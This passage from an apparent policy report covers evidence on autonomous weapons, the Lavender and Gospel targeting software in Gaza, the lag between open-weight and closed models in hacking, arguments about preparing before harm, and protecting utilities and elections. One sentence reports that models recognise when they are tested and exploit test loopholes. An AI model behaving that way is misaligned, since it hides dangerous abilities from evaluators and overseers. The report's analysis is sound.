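The code is the most important evidence. A missing antenna shows that nobody was steering at the end, but a drone on a pre-set route needs no antenna. The computer proves little by itself, since it could also help with navigation. However, *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that Bondar called it "the best proof" that Russia was testing autonomous targeting. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article did not show the one that killed the three people. As a party to the war, Ukraine also has a reason to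 publicise Russian crimes.

If the investigators are right, this was an autonomous weapon, although a person had limited its choice of targets to one small site. The case also shows that a weapon trained to attack objects can kill people when it misses its target. Ukraine is also testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets, according to its former defence minister. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

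The Hornet, an American drone, could matter far more because Ukraine has used so many of them. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Janes' reference work describes the system as able to detect, track and attack targets autonomously. That doesn't show that Ukraine has used it this way, and "AI targeting" could mean that a person approves what the software finds. But most of 10,000 strikes is more than 5,000, and if the Hornet selected its own target in 1% of those, there would have been at least 50 autonomous attacks.

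Russian sources do not settle whether the Hornet drone selects its own targets. In July the drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin told state media that the Americans had left the Hornet's choice of target entirely to software, which might hit a civilian bus (Фещук, 2026, *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*). In October he said that the drone had no "smart AI", only pre-set algorithms for navigation and recognition (Lenta.ru, 2026, *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли*). Both statements could be true, because a weapon can select a target without advanced AI, as the Harpy does with technology from the 1980s.

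The clearest demonstration of a drone choosing its own target took place outside war, on a snowy test range in Sweden in January 2026. The drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and bombed it. People had set the area and the rules in advance, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene, according to InternetUA, which drew on Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. The test shows that a small drone can select and strike a target within preset limits, but not how often it would choose correctly in a place with civilians and decoys.

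| Case | Did the weapon choose the target? | Main source | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Possibly | UN panel, working from a distance | Weak |
| Trial near Bakhmut | Yes, by one account | The drone's maker | Weak |
| Hornet, 2026 | Unknown | One anonymous defence source | Fair on numbers, weak on selection |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Probably, within one site | Ukrainian investigators; reporters saw similar wrecks | Moderate |
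| Swedish test, January 2026 | Yes | Companies involved in the test | Fairly good, but only on a range |

### Gaza: software that recommends people

The best-known reports about AI in Gaza concern software that suggests targets, not weapons that attack by themselves. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a program called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Another program, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

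People approved the targets and aircrews dropped the bombs, so neither program is an autonomous weapon. But the officers said they often spent only about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that rate, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. The officers also said the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. That would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, although the army did not attack everyone on the list.

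The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described its system as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence, and said analysts must check each target independently. The six officers were anonymous, but they had worked with the system and their accounts supported each other, so their testimony is stronger evidence than a single source would be. Outsiders still can't check the 10% figure or link particular deaths to Lavender.

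Software like this can contribute to large-scale killing even when no autonomous weapon is used. A rule that only requires a person to approve each attack would not prevent this, because a 20-second approval would satisfy the rule.

### Why outsiders can seldom check

Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, told The Verge that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". A video of the impact does not show the difference, which lies in the software and in what the operator did. The explosion often destroys the software, and the army keeps the records of the operator's actions.

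Radio silence is also ambiguous, because the operator may have chosen a target before jamming cut the link, or the drone may have been following a pre-set route. Investigators therefore need a fairly intact computer with readable code, as in Zaporizhzhia, or the operator's logs. The code can only show which modes a weapon has, unless the weapon also records which one was used.

People with direct knowledge of autonomous weapons often have reasons to mislead. Manufacturers exaggerate autonomy to buyers, governments attribute it to their enemies, and commanders may deny it to avoid legal trouble. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Ukrainian officers said people still decide when to use lethal force, while developers warned that autonomous weapons were getting closer. Both may be right about most drones, but the public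 cannot count the exceptions.

### The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. According to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, it would be the military's twelfth combatant command, which would put it on the same level as the commands that run American operations in the Pacific or in cyberspace. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component.

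*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable in an internal memo of 30 November. The Pentagon is to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by 31 December, nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command ready for its first operations by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass a law.

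The mission in the memo is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and to make attacks cheaper than the enemy's defences. Remotely controlled drones could do this, so the plan, despite its name, does not prove that the United States will let weapons choose their own targets. But a force with far more drones than pilots would have a strong reason to let each person supervise many of them, and the command will combine the purchasing power, training and career paths to do this on a large scale.

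### How these weapons go wrong

The best-documented errors come from air defence. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that the Patriot system had mistaken for an incoming missile, killing both of the jet's crew. The battery's crew could have stopped the launch, but the British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

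Software can also fail when conditions change. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for recognising missiles that had done well on images taken from one angle. On images from a different sensor and angle, it was right only about 25% of the time, but its confidence score was about 90%. Such high scores make the failure more dangerous, because a rule allowing a weapon to attack only at high confidence would not have caught most of the mistakes.

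Software that is equally accurate everywhere will still choose a larger share of wrong targets where military targets are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose a drone correctly recognises 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones. In a front-line area where half of 1,000 vehicles are military, it would pick out 475 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones. In a city where only 5 of 1,000 are military, it would pick out about 5 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so two-thirds of its targets would be wrong. A weapon's record at the front is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform in a city.

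Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person is willing to disagree with the AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from either a person or AI. Those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, while those who knew almost nothing about it tended to distrust it slightly. The participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so the results may not carry over to trained soldiers. But they suggest that a short introductory course could make operators trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors.

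None of this gives an error rate for autonomous weapons in war. Armies rarely publish their mistakes, and Kallenborn considers it an open question how often such errors happen in real use.

### The military case and how to test it

Supporters have a serious argument that autonomous weapons could save lives, because people also make bad decisions. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, believing that it was diving to attack them, although the ship's own computers showed it climbing. In a 2013 report that Rešlová also reprints, the UN expert Christof Heyns set out the view that autonomous weapons should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide, rather than with perfection. On that view, if machines proved better at telling soldiers from civilians, armies might have a duty to use them.

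Precision is the best-supported benefit, but almost all of the evidence concerns final guidance. Bondar estimates that drones hit more often when software steers the last part of the flight. This doesn't show that software chooses better targets than people do, and a very accurate weapon can hit the wrong vehicle. An army can get most of this benefit while a person still chooses the target.

Remote control has already taken pilots out of the aircraft, so autonomy adds less safety than it appears to. It could still protect drone crews, who often work close enough to the front for the enemy to find and attack them. A drone that needs no radio link would let them stay further back or leave after launching it.

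Defence against a swarm is probably the strongest case for letting a weapon fire without a human decision. If 100 drones arrive within five minutes, one operator has three seconds for each. A weapon that shoots only at small drones is also less likely to kill a civilian by mistake than one that attacks vehicles in a town, although debris can fall on people and the weapon could hit a passing crewed aircraft. These reasons do not justify autonomous attacks on people, because an operator rarely faces so many human targets in so little time.

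A fair test would give trained crews and autonomous weapons the same scenes, including civilians, decoys, surrendering soldiers and places new to the software. Independent judges would count wrongful attacks as well as hits. The test would also have to be very large to measure rare errors. To be 95% confident that a weapon picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a mistake, so ten successful launches are far too few.

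Much of the material for such a test already exists. InternetUA reports that the American company Enabled Intelligence has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to its library for training military AI. Independent testers could hold back part of that footage and compare the software's choices with those of experienced crews, without firing anything. They would still need field trials, because recorded video cannot show how people on the ground would react to the weapon.

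## Arguments for and against preparing before the harm

None of the three harms has yet happened in its extreme form, so the case for preparing now rests partly on reasoning about what could happen. Supporters say that defences take a long time to build, that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing needlessly, and that some mistakes are permanent. Most critics accept that some preparation is sensible, but disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts, and about whether it should restrict AI or strengthen the things AI might be used to attack.

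### Defences are slower than capabilities

The argument about lead time has two premises and a conclusion:

- A dangerous capability spreads from restricted models to freely available ones within months.
- Defences against it can take years to build.
- Defenders must therefore start before any model has the capability.

The best evidence for the first premise comes from a July 2026 study of hacking. AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models, whose parameters are private. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from February. It got about as far on AISI's simulated networks as a closed model from November 2025. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September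 2025.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI found that the model's hacking ability matched that of a closed model from February 2026 and its general ability matched that of one from December 2025, lags of about four and six months. GLM-5.2 was still well behind the strongest closed models, solving 39% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 66% for Claude Mythos Preview and about 70% for GPT-5.5.

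GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest test network in November 2026. If the lag between closed and open-weight models stays the same, an open-weight model will match it between March and June 2027. But AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. It also treats the comparison on simulated networks as weaker evidence, because it has only a few such networks. Those tests also do not show whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them.

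Whether the second premise holds depends on the defence. Suppose a utility needs 24 months to harden its networks. If a capability reaches an open-weight model seven months after it first appears in a restricted one, the utility must start 17 months before that first appearance. If the lag is four months, it must start 20 months before. With the older lag of six to ten months, a head start of 14 to 18 months would have been enough.

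This calculation applies to slow jobs, such as replacing old controllers. A utility can do some of the other work much faster. Changing a default password takes minutes, and basic steps like this would have stopped many of the attacks on American water systems in summer 2026.

Defenders have to rely on forecasts for those jobs. Mythos Preview first completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in April 2026, so a utility that needed 24 months to prepare should have started between August and November 2024. The British assessment of January 2024 expected AI to be little help in moving between machines, so a utility that trusted it would have had little reason to prepare for such an attack.

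The preparation window can also be shorter for some attackers. A state may have its own models, and the hackers in Anthropic's 2025 espionage case used a closed model despite its safeguards. The lag in hacking also doesn't apply to the other two harms. Political persuasion may have almost no window, because researchers have already trained a small open-weight model to persuade about as well as a leading closed one. The spread of autonomous weapons depends on factories and parts as well as software.

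The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this window an "adaptation buffer". Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Toner compares this falling cost to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could guard the large stockpiles at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

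Toner therefore thinks that governments cannot permanently keep a dangerous capability from spreading, and should use the buffer to build defences. They can lengthen the buffer by modestly delaying the capability's spread, or by predicting earlier which capabilities are coming. She concedes that this may not be enough, because the buffer may be too short, utilities may find the work too hard, or someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

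### Unequal costs

In their 2024 paper on extreme risks, Bengio and colleagues argued that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". They assume that the harm would be enormous and that preparation would require few resources by comparison, so preparing is worthwhile even if the harm is fairly unlikely. The argument depends on the size of both, but the paper gives no figures for either.

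Suppose a long blackout would cost $50 billion, and a programme costing $200 million a year would halve the yearly chance of one. If that chance is 2% without the programme, halving it to 1% prevents an expected loss of $500 million a year, which is more than the programme costs. If the chance is 0.1%, the programme prevents an expected loss of only $25 million a year. The programme breaks even when the chance is 0.8%.

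The result changes a great deal if the programme works less well or has other effects:

| Change to the example | Yearly chance of a blackout needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| The programme cuts the chance by a twentieth instead of half | 8% |
| It also does $300 million of harm a year | 2% |
| It also prevents $150 million of storm damage a year | 0.2% |
| It makes a blackout more likely | It never breaks even |

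The last row describes a real possibility. A rule that kept capable models away from criminals might also keep them away from the engineers who find and repair flaws in a utility's software. If the engineers would have gained more from the models than the criminals would have, the rule would make an attack more likely to succeed.

The probability p is also hard to estimate. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters gave chances of an AI catastrophe by 2030 that differed 35-fold. If estimates for this blackout varied as widely, from 0.1% to 3.5%, the programme would lose $175 million a year at the lowest estimate and gain $675 million a year at the highest.

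The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to guide policy. They argue that car insurers have records of past accidents and poker players have exact models of the game, but forecasters of AI risk have neither. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that expects very rapid AI progress, quotes this argument and replies that Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about AI eroding social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that either.

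The reply shows an inconsistency but doesn't improve the estimates. Still, a government can't avoid the question by refusing to estimate. If it rejects the programme because of its cost, it is in effect assuming that the yearly chance is below 0.8%. Judging whether the chance is clearly above or below that figure may be easier than estimating it exactly.

With a large enough imagined disaster, one could also use this argument to justify almost any measure, including two that contradict each other. If the possible loss were $5 trillion, the same programme would break even at a yearly chance of 0.008%, which is too small for anyone to tell apart from zero. The calculation is therefore most useful for losses that people can roughly estimate, and it does not work for a stolen election, which has no agreed price.

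### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The argument from irreversibility is that when nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is, developers should wait to release it until they know more. They can end a delay at any time but cannot take back a release, so waiting keeps open the option of changing course.

This argument is strongest for open-weight models, which a developer cannot monitor, fix for every user or withdraw after release. Their refusals also give little protection. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, but people who run the model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

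Delaying the release of an open-weight model also has drawbacks. AISI lists several benefits of these models: organisations can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and do safety research that needs access to its parameters. A later release can't make up for the benefits a hospital would have gained from using the model this year. Delay also achieves much less if a rival has already released an equally capable model.

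Armies can ground their own autonomous weapons, so deploying them is easier to reverse. But they can't recall weapons they have exported or the enemy has recovered, such as the Russian drones whose code Ukrainian experts read. Rivals that have built their own weapons in response may also refuse to give them up.

Lost public trust is probably slow to rebuild, though nobody has measured how much of it AI has destroyed.

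Governments can also make mistakes that are hard to undo. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that strict controls on AI could permanently expand the state's power over what people build and publish. Their main example is encryption, software that makes messages unreadable to outsiders. The US government once restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations rolled back these restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption.

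This history shows that officials can badly misjudge which technology is dangerous, and that a country can reverse a bad restriction, though slowly. Nobody can recall a model once it has been released. A restriction with an expiry date would be easier to reverse, because it would lapse unless lawmakers renewed it.

### How much evidence is enough?

The evidence dilemma is that acting early risks adopting a poor policy, while waiting risks being unprepared. Bengio and colleagues do not say which is worse, because their 2026 safety report makes no policy recommendations. They do, however, give a reason why waiting may not produce the missing evidence. Models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

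Supporters of "evidence-based" AI policy argue that strict rules should wait for strong evidence, because they impose large burdens that only a well-established risk justifies. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers took this position in a 2024 article on "highly committal" policies. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used a similar argument that year when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill.

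Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and much of the field depends on money from the firms that new rules would affect. A good safety record can also mislead people about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions and was destroyed on its tenth. A spacecraft with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each flight would complete nine flights safely about 39% of the time (0.9^9).

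Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later concluded that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

The comparison with tobacco shows how an industry can misuse uncertainty, but it doesn't prove that every call for evidence is an excuse. Tobacco companies cast doubt on deaths that were already happening, while the extreme harms from AI have not yet happened. The encryption case shows the opposite risk, because the government acted on a danger it had overestimated.

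Casper and colleagues resolve part of this dispute by distinguishing "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to pass process rules now, because requirements such as risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence.

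They consider the objection that the paperwork would burden developers, and answer that process rules are usually much less of a burden than bans and that the largest companies have already promised to do much of the work. They also consider the objection that the information could lead to stricter rules later, and reply that lawmakers would still have to decide, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. The second reply is a good one, but the first is weaker for small companies, which may not have made any promises.

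The two sides are closer on process rules than they appear. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 article also called for a registry, testing and incident reporting, but criticize it for giving governments no specific role in these. The main remaining disagreement is about burdensome restrictions.

The evidence for strengthening society's defences is also incomplete. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the 2026 safety report found large gaps in what researchers know about whether resilience measures work, even though funding for them has grown. A government that requires proof before it restricts a model should also require it before spending heavily on resilience measures such as media literacy classes.

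### Deciding in advance

If-then commitments can appeal to people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous, because they may still agree on what to do if it does. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues wanted major companies to publish detailed, independently scrutinized commitments of this kind to fill the gap until regulation was ready. They also wanted governments to adopt policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches a stated level of ability. Strict requirements would then start early if progress is fast and relax if it slows.

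This works best for quick responses, such as withholding a model from the public. It works poorly for the utility that needs 24 months, because only four to seven months may remain by the time a model has the dangerous ability. Slow work has to start when a model shows an earlier, weaker ability.

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a warning of 17 to 20 months covers about four doublings. If the dangerous level were a task that takes an expert 20 hours, preparation would have to begin when models could complete only tasks that take an expert 60 to 100 minutes.

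A trigger can also give less warning than planned if progress is faster than expected. Three months before that estimate, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months. On that basis, someone who wanted 20 months' warning would have set the trigger at tasks of about three and a half hours. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, that trigger would have given only about 12 months' warning.

A trigger also needs a reliable test. Bengio and colleagues note that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, because the model may do better with a slightly different set-up or with improvements added after training. They therefore recommend large safety margins, which means that some triggers will go off too early. That is acceptable for responses that take little effort, such as extra monitoring.

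### Resilience or restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan offer the best-known alternative to restricting AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, and argues that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligent AI would make things much worse. Their later essay gives the reasoning:

- Nuclear controls work partly because bombs need enriched uranium, but AI has no such bottleneck, and other developers can match the leading models within months.
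- Controls can therefore buy only a little time unless governments make them ever more intrusive.
- Governments should put most of their effort into helping society withstand and recover from attacks.

They also cite an encouraging precedent from software security. For years, free tools have found flaws in computer programs at a scale no person could match. Defenders used the same tools, with better access to their own systems, and became safer overall.

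The precedent is an imperfect guide because those tools find flaws, whereas the agents in AISI's tests found a way in and carried out the rest of the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that attackers, unlike companies, do not face a slow process of adopting new technology. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and accept that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

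Their essay therefore supports preparing by building resilience, and it adds to the case for starting early. Resilience needs money, new laws and cooperation between many agencies, which they think the US government has been poor at providing. That is partly why controls on a few AI companies look attractive, since the president can impose them alone. But if controls are the only defence, a discovery that makes powerful models much cheaper to train could defeat them all at once.

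Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, likewise argue that limiting access becomes harder as more developers can build advanced models, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Toner also supports short delays. She finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two rather than stop them forever. Much of the practical dispute is therefore about how long a delay should last and what powers a government would need to enforce it.

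Resilience is a less complete answer to political manipulation and autonomous weapons than to attacks on infrastructure. A utility can restore power, but an election authority may be unable to rerun a vote that a covert operation has decided. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their original essay, so their argument has little bearing on autonomous weapons.

### Present harms, incumbents and arms races

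Some critics fear that attention to future disasters draws money away from people AI already harms, for instance through fraud or discrimination. Bengio and colleagues answer that governments needn't choose, because present and future risks often have similar causes and solutions. This is largely true of hacking, since better security stops criminals now as well as AI agents later, but less true of drone swarms, since an expensive defence against them wouldn't help victims of fraud.

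Current research doesn't obviously favour distant risks. AI Futures Project estimates that, at major AI conferences, papers on problems such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. But misalignment covers only part of the three harms, and paper counts don't measure how governments divide their money or attention.

Safety rules may also protect the companies that are already ahead. A rule that costs each developer $5 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion, but almost 5% from Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, which had revenue of $105 million in 2025. Governments can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, though an exempt company might still build a dangerous model. The objection doesn't apply to spare transformers for the power grid or paper ballots, which cost AI developers nothing.

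Warnings could also contribute to an arms race. The Five Eyes agencies wrote in June 2026 that AI will transform attack as well as defence. Officials who keep hearing this may decide that their own country must have the best AI weapons first. A rival would respond to those weapons, so both countries would spend more and be no safer.

It is hard to tell how much warnings contribute to this. Armies have strong reasons to buy drones after watching the war in Ukraine, and would probably do so even if nobody wrote about the risks. The kind of preparation matters more. A foreign government may feel threatened by thousands of autonomous weapons, even if their owner describes them as defensive, but it won't feel threatened by a water company's ability to run its pumps by hand.

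### Measures that survive a wrong forecast

People with very different expectations about AI already agree on some measures. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* brings together Kapoor, Narayanan and three people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress speeds up dramatically. Both groups want developers to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors to test models, and governments to hire more technical experts. They also agree that current AI systems should not control critical systems on their own.

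Both groups also expected that AI would be unable to work alone for long periods until it matched top humans at almost everything. AISI's tests, in which models worked unaided for 15 to 43 hours, now make that doubtful. But the measures the groups agreed on are still useful because none of them relied on that forecast.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan similarly think some preparation is justified despite great uncertainty about how fast AI will improve and how severe the risks are. A "low-regret" measure is one people would be glad to have even if the danger turned out to be small.

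A simple way to find such measures is to ask whether they would be worth their cost if the AI attack never came. In the blackout example, a programme that prevented $200 million of storm damage a year would pay for itself even if the chance of an AI attack were zero.

| Measure | Benefit if the AI attack never comes | Forecast it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Manual controls and spare parts for utilities | Faster recovery from storms and breakdowns | None |
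| Replacing default passwords | Protection from ordinary hackers | None |
| Paper ballots | A way to check a disputed count | None |
| Incident reports and independent testing of models | Better evidence for later decisions | None |
| Defences against drone swarms for cities | Some protection from small drone attacks | Large attacks on cities are likely |
| A short delay before releasing a powerful open-weight model | More time to find faults | The model is dangerous and nobody else will soon release its equal |
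| A permanent ban on powerful open-weight models | Little, and the loss of useful models | The danger will last, and governments everywhere can enforce the ban |

Even the first four measures can be poor value if a government overpays for them or does far more than it needs to. The last three all depend on a forecast, but some require more confidence in it than others. A delay of a few months does little harm and ends by itself, so a moderate chance of serious danger could justify it. A permanent ban would need much stronger evidence, both that the danger is real and that the ban would work.

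## Protecting infrastructure and elections

Utilities and election authorities can make themselves harder to harm without knowing who will attack them, which model the attacker will use, or whether the attack will involve AI at all. For utilities, most of the work is ordinary security and maintenance. In the June statement that the NSA published, the Five Eyes leaders acknowledged that the steps they recommended "are not new, but are now urgent".

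### Closing the easy ways in

The cheapest step is to take control equipment off the public internet. Staff who need remote access connect through a gateway that checks who they are, so strangers scanning the internet can no longer find the equipment. The utility usually pays for a technician's time and a secure connection. In October 2024 Censys, a company that scans the internet, found nearly 400 control screens at American water utilities that outsiders could reach with a web browser. It told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the manufacturer. By May 2025, outsiders could view or operate fewer than 6% of them without a password.

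Many operators apparently leave equipment exposed because they don't know it is exposed. Someone has to keep looking for this equipment, since hackers still found many exposed controllers in the water attacks of summer 2026. Taking equipment offline does little to stop an intruder who arrives through the office network or a supplier.

Faster patching (installing updates that fix known flaws) closes some of those routes. If flaws come to light at random through the year, a utility that updates once a year leaves each flaw open for six months on average, while one that updates every three months leaves it open for about six weeks. By 2025, attackers were exploiting new flaws within days, so even the quarterly schedule is too slow for equipment that outsiders can reach.

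Testing and installing updates can interrupt a utility's service, as Sabin (2026) notes in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*. Corman (2026) told Congress that the control systems behind water pumps can be hard to patch and often lack the features needed to configure them securely. The lasting solution is to replace this equipment, but that can take years, so utilities have to protect it by isolating it in the meantime.

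### Running the plant by hand

If an intruder gets in, the length of the outage depends on whether staff can work without their computers. They need hand-operated valves and breakers, printed instructions, and clean copies of the software that runs each controller. They also need practice, because a backup that nobody has tried to restore may not work. The EPA gives water utilities a template for a response plan and a checklist that covers recovery.

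Most of the cost is wages and spare parts, which the utility's customers pay for. Two one-day drills a year for four workers take eight working days. The evidence comes from real recoveries, such as those in Ukraine in 2015 and Minnesota in 2026, rather than from trials.

### Reporting duties and minimum standards

When a utility reports an intrusion promptly, others can look for the same intruder. Operators have reasons to keep quiet, including embarrassment and lawsuits, so governments are making reporting compulsory.

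| Law | Deadlines for reporting | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 directive | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report in a month | In force, but many member states were late in passing their own laws |
| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | First notice in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 hours | Still in Parliament, with the Lords due to consider it on 7 December |
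| US: Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment | Congress passed the law in 2022, but the rule that applies it is not final |

The American rule has taken longest. CISA missed a legal deadline of October 2025 and sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still awaiting approval on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Many companies had asked for a narrower rule that fits better with other federal reporting duties. Industry groups are more supportive of voluntary sharing, and want Congress to pass a ten-year renewal of the 2015 law on sharing threat information (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity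 information-sharing law*).

The British bill would also cover significant intrusions that have not yet disrupted anything, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). That could include hidden access like Volt Typhoon's. Ministers added powers over risky technology suppliers (Townsend, *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). In October the government proposed another amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

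A House of Lords committee thought the bill would set a useful baseline but was too narrow. Martin (2026) adds in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the bill leaves out most of the public sector.

Minimum standards go further than reporting rules by requiring operators to take precautions. NIS2 requires backups, staff training and checks on suppliers. The most important organisations can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover if they don't comply. Most small firms are exempt. There is little evidence that such standards reduce harm. The British government says organisations with its basic security certificate, Cyber Essentials, make 92% fewer insurance claims for cyberattacks. But organisations that apply for the certificate are probably more careful to begin with, so the certificate may explain only part of the difference.

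### Why small American water utilities lag

Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky wrote in CyberScoop in October 2026 that the United States has about 450 large water systems, 4,500 medium-sized ones and 45,000 small ones that serve 3,300 people or fewer. Small systems are therefore about 90% of the total. Many of these can't afford security staff, and many also fall outside the EPA's authority.

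Even for larger systems, the EPA has no clear power to impose broad security standards. In 2023 it interpreted existing rules as giving it this power, but withdrew that interpretation after legal challenges and opposition from the water industry. It can still require larger systems to assess their risks and keep emergency plans. CIRCIA may not cover the small utilities either, because CISA's 2024 draft rule applied only to water systems serving more than 3,300 people.

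Lack of money is the other obstacle. In 2021 Congress authorised $250 million over five years for grants to water systems in communities of 10,000 people or more, partly for security. When a utility chief testified about the programme, Congress had provided only $5 million, or 2%, according to IBM's *Feds release urgent guidance for U.S. water sector*. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that CISA, which advises utilities, has also lost money and staff under the Trump administration.

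Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky propose a five-part federal plan centred on stronger defences for large utilities, hands-on help for small ones, and federal support for both. It makes sense to treat the two groups differently, because a large utility can hire specialists if the law requires it to, while a small one would have to break the law or raise its prices steeply.

A Senate bill, the Water Safety Shield Act, would set tiered standards and spend $600 million a year on water security. If the government divided that equally among 50,000 water systems, each would get $12,000 a year, far too little to employ a specialist, though ten small systems could perhaps share one.

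### The help that has begun

Four schemes for utilities started or expanded in the second half of 2026:

| Scheme | What utilities receive | Who pays | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water Watch Center | Monitoring for intruders, and advice | The centre, run by a rural water association and volunteer hackers | Rural utilities in 26 states so far |
| Project Watershed 250 | Security and AI tools | Not the utilities; 13 companies provide services | Texas, for six months |
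| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation | Equipment, software, installation and training | Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute | Up to 500 utilities |
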